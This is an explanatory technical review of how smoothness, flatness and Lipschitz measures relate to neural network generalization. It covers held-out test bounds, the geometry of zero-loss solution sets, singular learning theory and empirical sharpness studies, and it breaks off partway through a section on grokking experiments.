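# Smoothness and local behaviour of trained neural networks: what is proved, and what perturbation tests can show

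## The claim about performance and the terms needed to judge it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the function's outputs match the correct answers on a collection of examples. People then use the network on inputs outside that collection and want to know how often it will be right. One approach is to measure how smooth the network is, meaning how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, or how much its fit to the training examples worsens when its weights change slightly. Whether smoothness can support a claim about performance depends a good deal on the claim.

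A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (the pixel values of a photograph, say) and θ is the list of parameters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes the basic design, in which the input passes through a series of layers that each multiply a vector by a matrix of weights and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The training loss is the penalty for wrong outputs, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving θ a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The step size controls how far each move goes.

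Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and they commonly fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation. Nagarajan notes that the term originally meant zero squared error, but many people now use it more loosely to mean zero misclassifications. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and it never quite reaches zero. The solution set is therefore all parameter settings of one architecture with zero or near-zero training loss.

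A toy model shows that parameter settings that interpolate the training data can give very different outputs on a new input. Let the input be a pair of numbers and the output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2. Every θ with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 interpolates, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). On the new input (1, −1), these three settings give 0, 2 and 198.

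Real networks have the same freedom. Nagarajan recounts a well-known 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters replaced every training label with a random one and trained a network on them. The network still reached zero training error, but it did no better than guessing on test images. The same architecture, trained by the same procedure on the true labels, also reached zero training error and did far better than guessing on test images.

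The generalization gap is the error on fresh data (new examples from the same distribution as the training data) minus the error on the training data. In-distribution performance means the average error on fresh data, which equals the gap when the training error is zero. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) also uses "generalization" for performance on data from a different distribution, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

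### Two meanings of "smooth"

Smoothness in input space concerns f as a function of x with the weights held fixed. The input Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its norm at a point is the fastest rate at which the output can change there. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs u and v:

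K = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖.

The constant K is global when taken over every possible input and local when taken over a small region. For a differentiable function on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), K equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region. Measuring the Jacobian at sampled points therefore gives only a lower bound on K, however many points are sampled. Computing K exactly is NP-hard in general, as Luo reports, so published values are usually either upper bounds or estimates, which may be lower than K.

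Smoothness in parameter space describes how the training loss varies with the parameters θ when the examples are held fixed. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. A minimum is flat if the loss rises little when the parameters move slightly, and sharp if it rises a lot. In a direction with curvature λ, one gradient descent step with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. A minimum is stable if its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, since gradient descent with that step size can settle there.

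A model can be at a flat minimum of the loss without being insensitive to its input, and vice versa. Take the one-parameter model f(x; θ) = θx with squared loss and a single training example whose correct answer is 1. If the training input is 0.1, fitting it exactly requires θ = 10, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to θ is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so the minimum is flat but the function is steep. If the training input is 10, then θ = 0.1 and the second derivative is 200, so the minimum is sharp but the function changes slowly with its input. An argument from flatness to insensitivity therefore needs a further premise.

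In many networks the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is continuous and piecewise linear in its input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) gives the exact definition: a finite number of polytopes (regions with flat sides) cover the input space, and the function is affine (linear plus a constant) on each. The result extends to convolutional and residual layers, because these are linear maps too. It holds for one fixed setting of the parameters, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) makes explicit, so two members of the solution set can divide the input space quite differently.

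Inside a region, the Jacobian is constant. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) defines the boundaries between regions as the points where the gradient is discontinuous. Gaines (2026) points out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that all the bending happens at these boundaries. A ReLU network is therefore not smooth in the sense of elementary calculus, which requires continuous derivatives. When people call one smooth, they mean that its slopes are small or change little from one region to the next. A Jacobian measured at a real input describes the region around that input exactly, but the region may be tiny.

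Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are not piecewise linear, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another. Luo adds that standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so only local constants make sense for it.

### Three claims about performance

Someone who says that a smooth network performs well may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. An average-error claim is that the network's mean error is low on fresh inputs from the training distribution. A rare-region claim is about inputs that the distribution produces so seldom that a test set contains few or none of them. A ranking claim is that one network is better than another on data for which nobody has the correct answers.

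The average-error claim needs no theory of smoothness. It needs a held-out test set: labelled examples from the training distribution that played no part in training or in model selection. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this splitting of the data the one simple trick on which machine learning turns. The guarantee behind it is Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent, bounded quantities. Score each of m test examples 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

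ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With m = 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points. If a network errs on 4.00% of those examples, its true error is below 5.36% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many examples. The formula does not include the number of parameters, a Lipschitz constant or a Hessian, so it applies equally to smooth and highly irregular networks.

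The same calculation fails on the training set, as Nagarajan explains. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before the data are drawn. For each such function, datasets that give a misleading error rate are rare, but the inequality does not identify them. Training chooses the function after the data are drawn, and may choose one for which this dataset is misleading. The standard solution is uniform convergence, which requires the measured and true error to be close for every function in a class simultaneously. The resulting bound includes a term for the size or complexity of the class. In the classical version, the gap is at most about √(p/m), with p parameters and m training examples. For a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that is about 4.5, or 450 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

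A held-out result can also mislead when its conditions fail. Near-duplicate test examples, such as successive frames of one video, are not independent, so 10,000 of them may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent examples. The test set must also come from the distribution of interest, since error measured on last year's users may differ from error on current users. Finally, the score must be bounded, so the margin above holds for error rates but not for average cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

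The most common worry is repeated use of the test set. If a team fixes 1,000 networks in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, dividing the 5% failure probability among them widens the margin only to 2.3 percentage points. If the team instead changes its network in response to each test score, the network comes to depend on the test set, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) repeats the standard warning that such adaptive reuse can invalidate the inference. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, comparing the public ranking, which contestants could consult throughout, with a final ranking from a test set used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That is reassuring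 about those competitions, but a final, untouched test set is still needed, because the study relied on such sets to check for overfitting.

### What a test set leaves open

Suppose that some region of the input space has probability 1 in 10,000 under the training distribution. The chance that 10,000 independent test examples include none from the region is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%, and the chance that they include exactly one is also about 37%. Nearly three in four such test sets would therefore contain at most one example from the region. If the network is wrong everywhere in the region, those errors add 0.01 percentage points to its average error, which is much smaller than the margin of 1.36 points. The claim about average error still holds, but a service that handles a million inputs a day from the same distribution would make about 100 of these mistakes daily.

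More test data helps slowly. A test set needs about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including even one from the region. Collecting a hundred from the region takes about a million test examples, and those hundred estimate the error rate there only to within 13.6 percentage points. A tester who can identify the region in advance should sample it directly, but that isn't possible for a region nobody has thought of.

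Smoothness could let us extend what we know about inputs with known answers to nearby inputs. The network's margin at an input, γ, is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the local Lipschitz constant is K, moving the input by a distance r changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2·K·r. The predicted class therefore cannot change while r is below γ/(√2·K). With γ = 2 and K = 10, this limit is about 0.14.

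This proves something only about the network's output. Concluding that the output is correct also requires assuming that the right answer stays the same over that distance, which is a fact about the world. The argument also applies to fresh inputs only if they lie that close to a training input. The covering radius is the distance within which nearly every fresh input has a training input, but the exceptions are the very inputs at issue. A region of probability one in a million has about a 95% chance of containing none of 50,000 training inputs, and the argument then has no training input there to start from. Luo writes that a lower Lipschitz constant makes the mapping smoother and so improves the network's ability to generalize. The first part is close to a definition, but the second cannot hold without qualification, since a network that gives the same answer to every input has a Lipschitz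 constant of zero and is wrong on nine tenths of a balanced ten-class test.

The other option is to create inputs for the sparse regions. A synthetic input is made by altering, mixing or generating data instead of collecting it. An alteration that leaves the correct answer unchanged, as a slight shift of a photograph usually does, is a label-preserving perturbation. Researchers commonly assume that real inputs lie on or near a thin region of input space, called the data manifold, and an altered input may fall off it. Using accuracy on synthetic inputs to estimate accuracy on real ones therefore requires separate evidence.

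Nagarajan gives three possible reasons to want a theoretical bound on average error when held-out data can supply a tight one: to explain, to predict and to improve the training algorithm. The held-out bound doesn't explain why the network does well on unseen data; it only shows that it does. Nagarajan provisionally requires an explanation to use no more information than the learner had, though the thesis later questions this rule. The rule leads theorists to study the training data and properties such as flatness. By that standard, a bound that is far too large can still be instructive if it rises and falls with the true gap, for instance as the labels get noisier. But such a bound is not evidence that a particular network has low error. A bound meant to improve the training algorithm should be judged by whether the new algorithm yields better networks.

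The ranking claim matters when a team wants to predict how well networks will perform without using labelled test data. Labels cost money, and a team that has them would often rather train on them. If the team only has to choose between networks, a measure need not give the right error rate as long as it puts them in the right order. Smoothness measures are one candidate, and Nagarajan's method is another. It trains copies of a network separately and counts how often two of them disagree on fresh unlabelled inputs. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image sets, this rate closely tracked the test error. The theory behind the match assumes that the copies, taken together, are well calibrated, so that answers to which they jointly give 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, and checking this on a new distribution requires labels.

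## What is proved about the set of zero-loss solutions

The toy model with one training example had two parameters and one equation to satisfy. One equation usually removes one dimension, and the solutions formed a line, θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. The same count works for real networks. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, considered a network with n parameters, a single number as output, smooth activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions between layers) and d training examples with distinct inputs, where n is greater than d. Cooper proved that under squared loss the solution set, unless it is empty, is a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the training labels.

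The proof collects the d training errors into one function,

H(θ) = ( f(x₁; θ) − y₁, …, f(x_d; θ) − y_d ),

which sends each parameter setting to a list of d numbers. A solution is a θ with H(θ) = 0. Suppose that at every solution the matrix of derivatives of H has rank d, so that small moves of θ can change the d errors independently. Then d of the parameters are locally functions of the other n − d, and the solutions form a smooth surface of that dimension. The rank might be lower at some solution, and Sard's theorem, a standard result in differential topology, deals with this case. The error lists that H produces at points of lower rank fill no volume in d-dimensional space. Arbitrarily close to zero there is therefore an error list r that H never produces at such a point, and adding r to the labels turns the solutions of H(θ) = r into the new zero-loss set.

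Cooper also showed that the set is not empty if the last hidden layer has at least d units and the activation is zero for negative numbers and increases smoothly for positive ones. The construction projects the training inputs onto a line, sorts them, and places the threshold of each unit just below one input. Each unit then outputs zero on all earlier inputs, so the output weights can be found one after another. To meet this condition with 50,000 training examples, the last hidden layer would need at least 50,000 units.

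If a network has several outputs, each example contributes one equation per output, so fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images gives 500,000 equations. For a network with ten million parameters, the solution set would then have dimension 9.5 million.

Two details limit how far this carries over to classifiers. First, the theorem covers almost every list of labels, so it may fail for the zeros and ones usually used to code classes. Second, cross-entropy has no zero-loss set in the strict sense. If a solution is instead any θ that gives zero misclassifications, the conditions are inequalities requiring the correct class to score highest. Any small enough change to θ preserves them, so this solution set has the full dimension n.

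### ReLU networks and singular points

Cooper's theorem excludes the ReLU, which has a kink at zero. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves a local version for fully connected ReLU networks. Near almost every parameter setting θ, the settings that produce the same training outputs as θ form a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of parameters minus the rank of the parameter Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs on all training inputs with respect to the parameters. If such a θ fits the data, the surface consists of the nearby solutions.

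The rank depends on which hidden units are active on which training inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = b·ReLU(ax + c) + e, and the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If the unit is inactive on all three inputs, only e affects the outputs, so the rank is 1 and the local dimension is 4 − 1 = 3. If the unit is active on all three, the outputs lie on a straight line, which is determined by its slope and height, so the rank and the local dimension are both 2. If the unit is inactive at 0 and active at 1 and 2, the three outputs can vary independently, so the rank is 3 and the local dimension is 1, which is the value n − d from Cooper's count. When all three labels equal 5, the solution set contains a three-dimensional piece in which the unit is inactive on all three inputs and e = 5. Equal labels are exceptional among all possible triples, but repeated labels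 are common in classification datasets.

The theorem holds for "almost every θ", which leaves out a set of parameters with zero volume. The solution set under squared loss normally has zero volume too, so a particular solution could lie in the excluded set. To check a trained network, one can confirm that no hidden unit receives exactly zero on any training input and that the rank stays the same under small random changes of θ.

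The zero-loss set of a smooth network can have corners or crossings only at singular points, which *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) defines as points where the parameter Jacobian is not of full rank. The paper uses Sard's theorem to prove that, for almost every dataset, the zero-loss set of a sufficiently smooth network has no singular points. In a ReLU network, corners can also appear where a hidden unit switches on or off for some training input.

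The model f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, is an example of the exception. When it is trained on the single input 1 with label y, the zero-loss solutions are the points where ab = y. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are b and a. Both are zero only at a = b = 0, where the output is 0, so only the label y = 0 has a singular solution. The solution set is a smooth curve for every label except y = 0, where it is two lines that cross at the origin.

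### One function at many curvatures

Now let the label be 1 and the loss be ½(ab − 1)². The solutions form the curve ab = 1. On this curve, the second derivatives of the loss are b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 1. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, is a² + b², and the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. The eigenvalue in the direction along the curve is therefore zero, and the other is a² + b². This agrees with Cooper's general result that the Hessian at a regular solution has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues.

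The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but both settings give the same function, f(x) = x, and so make the same predictions on every input. Gradient descent can settle at the first point with a step size of up to 1, but at the second only with a step size of up to about 0.02. The difference in trace therefore matters for training, but it cannot affect performance on fresh data. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that such rescaling does not change the rank of the parameter Jacobian, though it does change the usual measures of flatness.

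Equally flat solutions can also compute different functions. On the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, the Hessian of the squared loss is the same at every point, but the solutions make very different predictions on new inputs. Using flatness to predict test error therefore requires information beyond the geometry of the solution set, such as which solutions training tends to reach.

### Whether the solutions are connected

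The dimension of the solution set does not determine whether every two solutions can be joined by a path within the set. The curve ab = 1 has two branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) has to pass through a = 0, where the loss is ½.

Adding a second hidden unit removes this barrier. The model is now f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the first unit starts at (1, 1) with the second at (0, 0). The first unit can shrink to (0, 0) while the second grows to (1, 1). The first can then grow to (−1, −1) while the second shrinks back to (0, 0). The loss stays at zero if a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ is kept at 1 throughout. Extra units can therefore connect solutions that were separate in a smaller network, though this example doesn't prove that they always do.

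For real networks the evidence is mostly numerical. The usual test takes two independently trained solutions θ and θ′ and computes the training loss at points along the straight line (1 − t)θ + tθ′, for t between 0 and 1. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, recount that experiments published in 2018 often found a loss barrier on this line. Researchers could avoid it by training the corner points of a bent path, and later work lowered the barrier on the straight line by first reordering equivalent hidden units. The existence of such low-loss paths between solutions is called mode connectivity. Low loss at the measured points does not prove that an exact zero-loss path exists.

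A failed search is even weaker evidence that a solution is isolated. Zambon and colleagues studied a one-hidden-layer network with 1,000 trained weights and 50 hidden units, in which each unit receives its own block of the inputs. They gave it 1,800 random inputs with random labels, close to the most that gradient descent could fit. A random sampler started from a solution found by gradient descent stayed near its starting point at low loss, as though the solution were isolated. The researchers then ran the sampler on two copies of the network, starting from different solutions, and added a penalty whenever the copies moved further apart than their closest approach so far. The copies met, and neither misclassified a training example on the way. The solutions were therefore connected by winding paths that the first method had missed.

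The same team found a simpler structure when there are far fewer examples per weight. Here a solution is a weight vector that misclassifies no training examples, and the path between two solutions is the shortest one that keeps the size of the weight vector fixed. Between two typical solutions, the training error becomes positive as soon as the path leaves either end. But if one end has a large enough margin on every training example, the whole path is free of errors. A set is called star-shaped if it has a core with direct paths to every other member. There is no general theorem that solution sets have this shape. The argument is a physics calculation that takes the number of weights and hidden units to infinity and assumes that the solution space has a certain symmetry. Zambon and colleagues checked related predictions of the theory by simulation, and they cite numerical evidence from others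 of star shapes in deep networks.

Statistical physicists arrived at a different picture for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The simplest is the binary perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, review calculations for random inputs with random labels. Solutions exist up to about 0.833 examples per weight. A solution picked uniformly from the whole set is typically isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires changing a sizeable fraction of the weights. There are also dense clusters, in which each solution has a great many others close by. These clusters make up a vanishing share of all solutions, but efficient learning algorithms end up in them.

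This doesn't contradict Cooper, whose theorem needs weights that can vary continuously. Most of these results come from the replica method, which averages the logarithm of the number of solutions over random datasets. The method does the calculation for a whole number of copies of the system, then extends the formula to zero copies, a step with no general justification. Later proofs confirmed its predictions for the magnetic model on which physicists developed it. A further claim about the perceptron is that the densest clusters break apart at about 0.77 examples per weight and that learning becomes hard from there. Zecchina and Perrupato describe this claim as a conjecture.

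The behaviour of a uniformly drawn solution is poor evidence about a trained one, so arguments like "most solutions generalize badly, so this network probably does", or the reverse, are weak. Zecchina and Perrupato also discuss a model with more parameters than it needs, in which most solutions are isolated and generalize poorly, even in the regime where learning is easy. Algorithms that aim for those solutions would take exponentially long to find one.

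### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian describes a minimum only through its second derivatives, which is too little at a singular point. The local learning coefficient, written λ, uses volume instead. Take all parameter settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε, and let V(ε) be their volume. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the standard expansion: as ε goes to zero,

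V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so that more of the nearby settings are nearly as good as the solution itself.

For the loss a² + b², the points (a, b) where the loss is at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss b², with a and b restricted to between −1 and 1, they form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ = ½. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ.

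The loss (ab)² is the singular case with label 0 from above. Its solutions are the two crossing lines, and at the crossing every second derivative is zero. A reading of the Hessian there would suggest that the loss is flat in all directions. To find the volume, write t = √ε and look for the settings in the same square with |ab| ≤ t. In one quarter of the square, every b qualifies when a is below t, and for larger a only those b up to t/a do. The area of the quarter is t + t·ln(1/t), and the total is

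V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The exponent is still ½, but the multiplicity is now 2, and the logarithm accounts for the extra area near the crossing. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.224, compared with 0.04 for the loss b². At ε = 10⁻⁸ it is about ten times the area for b², and the ratio keeps growing as ε falls.

On the curve ab = 1, by contrast, λ is ½ everywhere. The band of near-solutions is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but this affects only the constant c. Cullen and colleagues stress that λ does not change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters, whereas the trace of the Hessian does.

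The link to generalization comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it with data. After N examples, the weight the learner gives to the neighbourhood of a solution is approximately exp(−N·L_N)·N^(−λ), where L_N is the training loss at the solution. If two neighbourhoods have equal training loss but their values of λ differ by 1, the one with the lower λ gets roughly 10,000 times the weight when N is 10,000, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms. The same λ also determines how the learner's expected error falls as N grows.

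This result assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the model is smooth enough near the solution, that the learner's initial distribution gives that neighbourhood positive weight, and that N is large. It concerns a Bayesian average over many parameter settings, while gradient descent produces a single one. Cullen and colleagues argue that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often resembles Bayesian sampling, but they treat when training moves from one solution to another as an empirical question.

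The loss in the definition of λ is also the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution. For the training loss, under squared loss with one output, λ equals d/2 at every solution where the parameter Jacobian has full rank d, because exactly d directions raise the loss there. λ therefore cannot rank these solutions. Differences can come only from solutions of lower rank, or from estimates made at a tolerance well above zero, where the constant and other details still affect the result.

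Cullen and colleagues derived λ in closed form for networks with one hidden layer and the activation z². With D inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, and while K is small enough, a generic solution has

λ = K(D + p − 1)/2.

This value of λ is half the number of parameters, after subtracting one per hidden unit because rescaling a unit leaves the function unchanged. With 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units, λ is 100, whereas half the raw parameter count is 105. A solution that effectively uses only 5 distinct units has λ = 50, provided it is itself generic. In this setting, a low λ therefore corresponds to a function that fewer units could compute.

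Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on test data only much later. They used networks trained on addition modulo a prime number. Estimates of λ from the training data tracked the onset of good test performance and correlated with the length of the delay under different training settings. This is encouraging for using λ to follow training on that task, but the evidence is a correlation in small networks on one kind of arithmetic, and the researchers knew from test data when performance had improved.

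### Where unseen inputs enter

The results on dimension, singular points and paths between solutions use only the training inputs, the training labels and the architecture, so they don't describe how a network behaves on other inputs. The star-shaped set of Zambon and colleagues is an especially clear example. The labels in that calculation are random, so every network in the star has an expected error of 50% on fresh examples.

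Any claim about new inputs requires a data model, which is an assumption about how inputs and labels arise. Singular learning theory assumes independent draws from one distribution. Zecchina and Perrupato add a data model when they let a second perceptron, the "teacher", produce the labels. This is the setting in which dense clusters can be said to generalize well.

Musat's first experiment used the toy model whose zero-loss solutions form the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, with the same single training example, and added a small penalty on large weights. From (−1, 1), gradient descent quickly reached about (0, 2), where the training loss was almost zero. The penalty then moved the weights slowly along the line to about (1, 1), and the test loss fell because Musat had generated the test labels by the rule y = x₁ + x₂. If the rule had been y = 2x₂, the training example, solution set and path of the weights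 would have been the same, but the test loss would have risen.

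## Whether flatness predicts test error

Equally flat solutions can compute different functions, so flatness cannot guarantee low test error. But among the networks people train in practice, flatter ones could still tend to have lower test error. Researchers have studied this for almost thirty years, and their results depend heavily on how they measured flatness and which networks they compared.

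### The original case

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima should generalize better because they can be written down in fewer digits. The weights at a flat minimum need less precision, as Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) explain in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. If moving one weight a distance δ from the minimum raises the loss by ½λδ², then rounding that weight to within √(2ε/λ) raises the loss by at most ε. If λ is 100 times smaller, the rounding can be ten times coarser, which saves about 3.3 binary digits. Few networks have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit a large training set without capturing a real pattern. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training algorithm, which searches for flat minima, gave the smallest generalization gap in their tests on two-class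 problems.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues linked flatness to batch size, the number of training examples used to compute each step of gradient descent, in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They found that networks trained with much larger batches than the usual 32 to 512 examples did worse on test data and ended at sharper minima, as Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) recount in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*. The proposed explanation was that small batches make the steps noisy, and the noise carries the weights out of narrow basins.

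Large batches might, however, raise sharpness and test error through separate mechanisms. The two would then be correlated even though neither affects the other, and the correlation might disappear when something other than batch size changes.

### The rescaling objection

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). As with a single ReLU unit, multiplying a whole layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z).

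Rescaling does change the curvature, however. Moving a first-layer weight by δ in the rescaled network has the same effect as moving it by δ/α in the original, so the second derivatives for that layer fall by a factor of α². Moving a weight in the next layer by δ has the same effect as moving it by αδ in the original, so those second derivatives rise by a factor of α². With α = 100, they are 10,000 times larger. As long as the loss had some curvature in the second layer to begin with, increasing α can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any predictions. Sharp minima, as measured by the Hessian, therefore need not generalize badly.

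The objection also shows the flaw in the simple version of the description-length argument. The length of the description depends on how precisely each weight must be specified relative to its size. A weight that is 100 times smaller and must be rounded 100 times more finely still needs the same number of significant digits.

The objection does not show that training produces such lopsided networks. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, discourages them, because for a given function the penalty is smallest when the layers have balanced scales. On the curve ab = 1, for example, it favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1). Ordinary sharpness might therefore still rank networks correctly if the same training procedure produces them all and fixes their scales.

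### Measures that survive rescaling

Most researchers replied by changing the measure. Adaptive sharpness considers changes in proportion to each weight's size. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, define it through the adaptive Hessian

H = diag(|w|) · ∇²L(w) · diag(|w|),

which multiplies each second derivative of the training loss L by the sizes of the two weights involved. When a first-layer weight grows by α, its second derivative shrinks by α² and the two factors of |w| restore the α². On the curve ab = 1, where the ordinary trace varies so much, the trace of the adaptive Hessian is 2 at every point.

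Second derivatives describe only very small moves. Cheng and colleagues therefore also use a version with moves of a definite size σ,

S(σ) = E[ L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w) ] / σ²,

where each weight gets its own random δ from the standard normal distribution and E is the average over many draws. At σ = 0.5, a typical weight moves by something like half its own size.

Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, usually concerns only the last layer. That layer receives a list of numbers h, called features, and computes one score per class as the product of h with a weight vector w_k. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities p_k. For a single training example, the definition that Opazo (2026) gives in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* works out to

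κ = ‖h‖² · Σ_k p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖², with w̄ = Σ_k p_k w_k,

and the value for a training set is the average over its examples. Despite the name, a small κ means flat and a large κ means sharp. Multiplying h by α and dividing the weights by α leaves κ unchanged.

The formula contains the network's probabilities but not the correct label, so κ is close to zero when the network gives one class a probability near 1, even if that class is wrong. If there are two classes whose scores differ by z, and h points along the difference between their weight vectors, then κ = z²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the favoured class. At z = 4, p is 98.2% and κ is 0.28, while at z = 10, p is 99.995% and κ is 0.0045. The predicted class is the same, but κ differs by a factor of about 60. Anyone comparing two networks by κ therefore has to know how close to 1 each network's probabilities are on its training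 data.

The theory linking κ to test performance also assumes that the training examples are representative of the whole distribution in feature space, and that the correct label stays the same when the features change slightly (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025, *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*). Neither assumption can be checked from the weights alone.

### A comparison across 2,187 networks

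The best-known large test of flatness, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), compared more than 40 measures on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The team varied seven training settings, with three possible values for each, and trained one network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated the main experiment five times and also trained networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, which brought the total above 10,000.

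The team stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01, and discarded networks that never got there. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss could have predicted the gap. The team also used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), because networks trained with it often could not reach 0.01.

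Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which counts +1 for every pair of networks that the measure and the generalization gap put in the same order and −1 for every other pair, then averages over all pairs. Leaving ties aside, τ = 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly. A second score, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single setting, then averages over the seven settings. This guards against measures that score well because of one setting. A measure that reflected only depth would get τ = 0.362 but Ψ = 0.11.

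The most successful measure was a form of sharpness based on how far the weights can move in the most harmful direction before the training error reaches 10%, with each weight allowed to move in proportion to its size. It scored τ = 0.484, or about 74% of pairs in the right order, and Ψ = 0.516. Simple measures of size did much worse. The norm of the weights scored τ = 0.073, and a bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) scored τ = −0.537, so it put most pairs in the wrong order.

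To judge how useful a score of 0.484 is, we can compare it with the scores Jiang and colleagues gave to rules of thumb that practitioners already use, such as "more dropout gives a smaller gap". (Dropout switches off random units during training.) The table gives τ for networks that differ only in the setting named.

| Setting that varies | Sharpness | Rule of thumb | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
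| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 | deeper is better |
| Learning rate (step size) | 0.762 | 0.733 | higher is better |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 | more is better |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 | smaller is better |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | −0.055 | momentum SGD, then Adam, then RMSProp |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 | wider is better |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 | more is better |

For four of the seven settings, sharpness does about as well as a rule that requires no measurement, or a little worse. For dropout, it is barely better than chance, while the rule is almost perfect. Sharpness helps more when several settings change at once and the rules conflict, but only modestly. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much it reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap once up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, it removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty.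 Even the true gap, with random noise of two percentage points added, removed only 16.4%, so the task is hard for any measure.

These were small image classifiers from 2019, and the team acknowledged that they did not resemble networks in production.

### Does making a network sharper make it worse?

A ranking study cannot show whether sharpness itself increases test error. Han and colleagues tried to find out by intervening. They began with grokking, in which performance on test data improves late in training, and trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with three random seeds. κ stayed high while the network was only memorizing and fell sharply around when it began to generalize.

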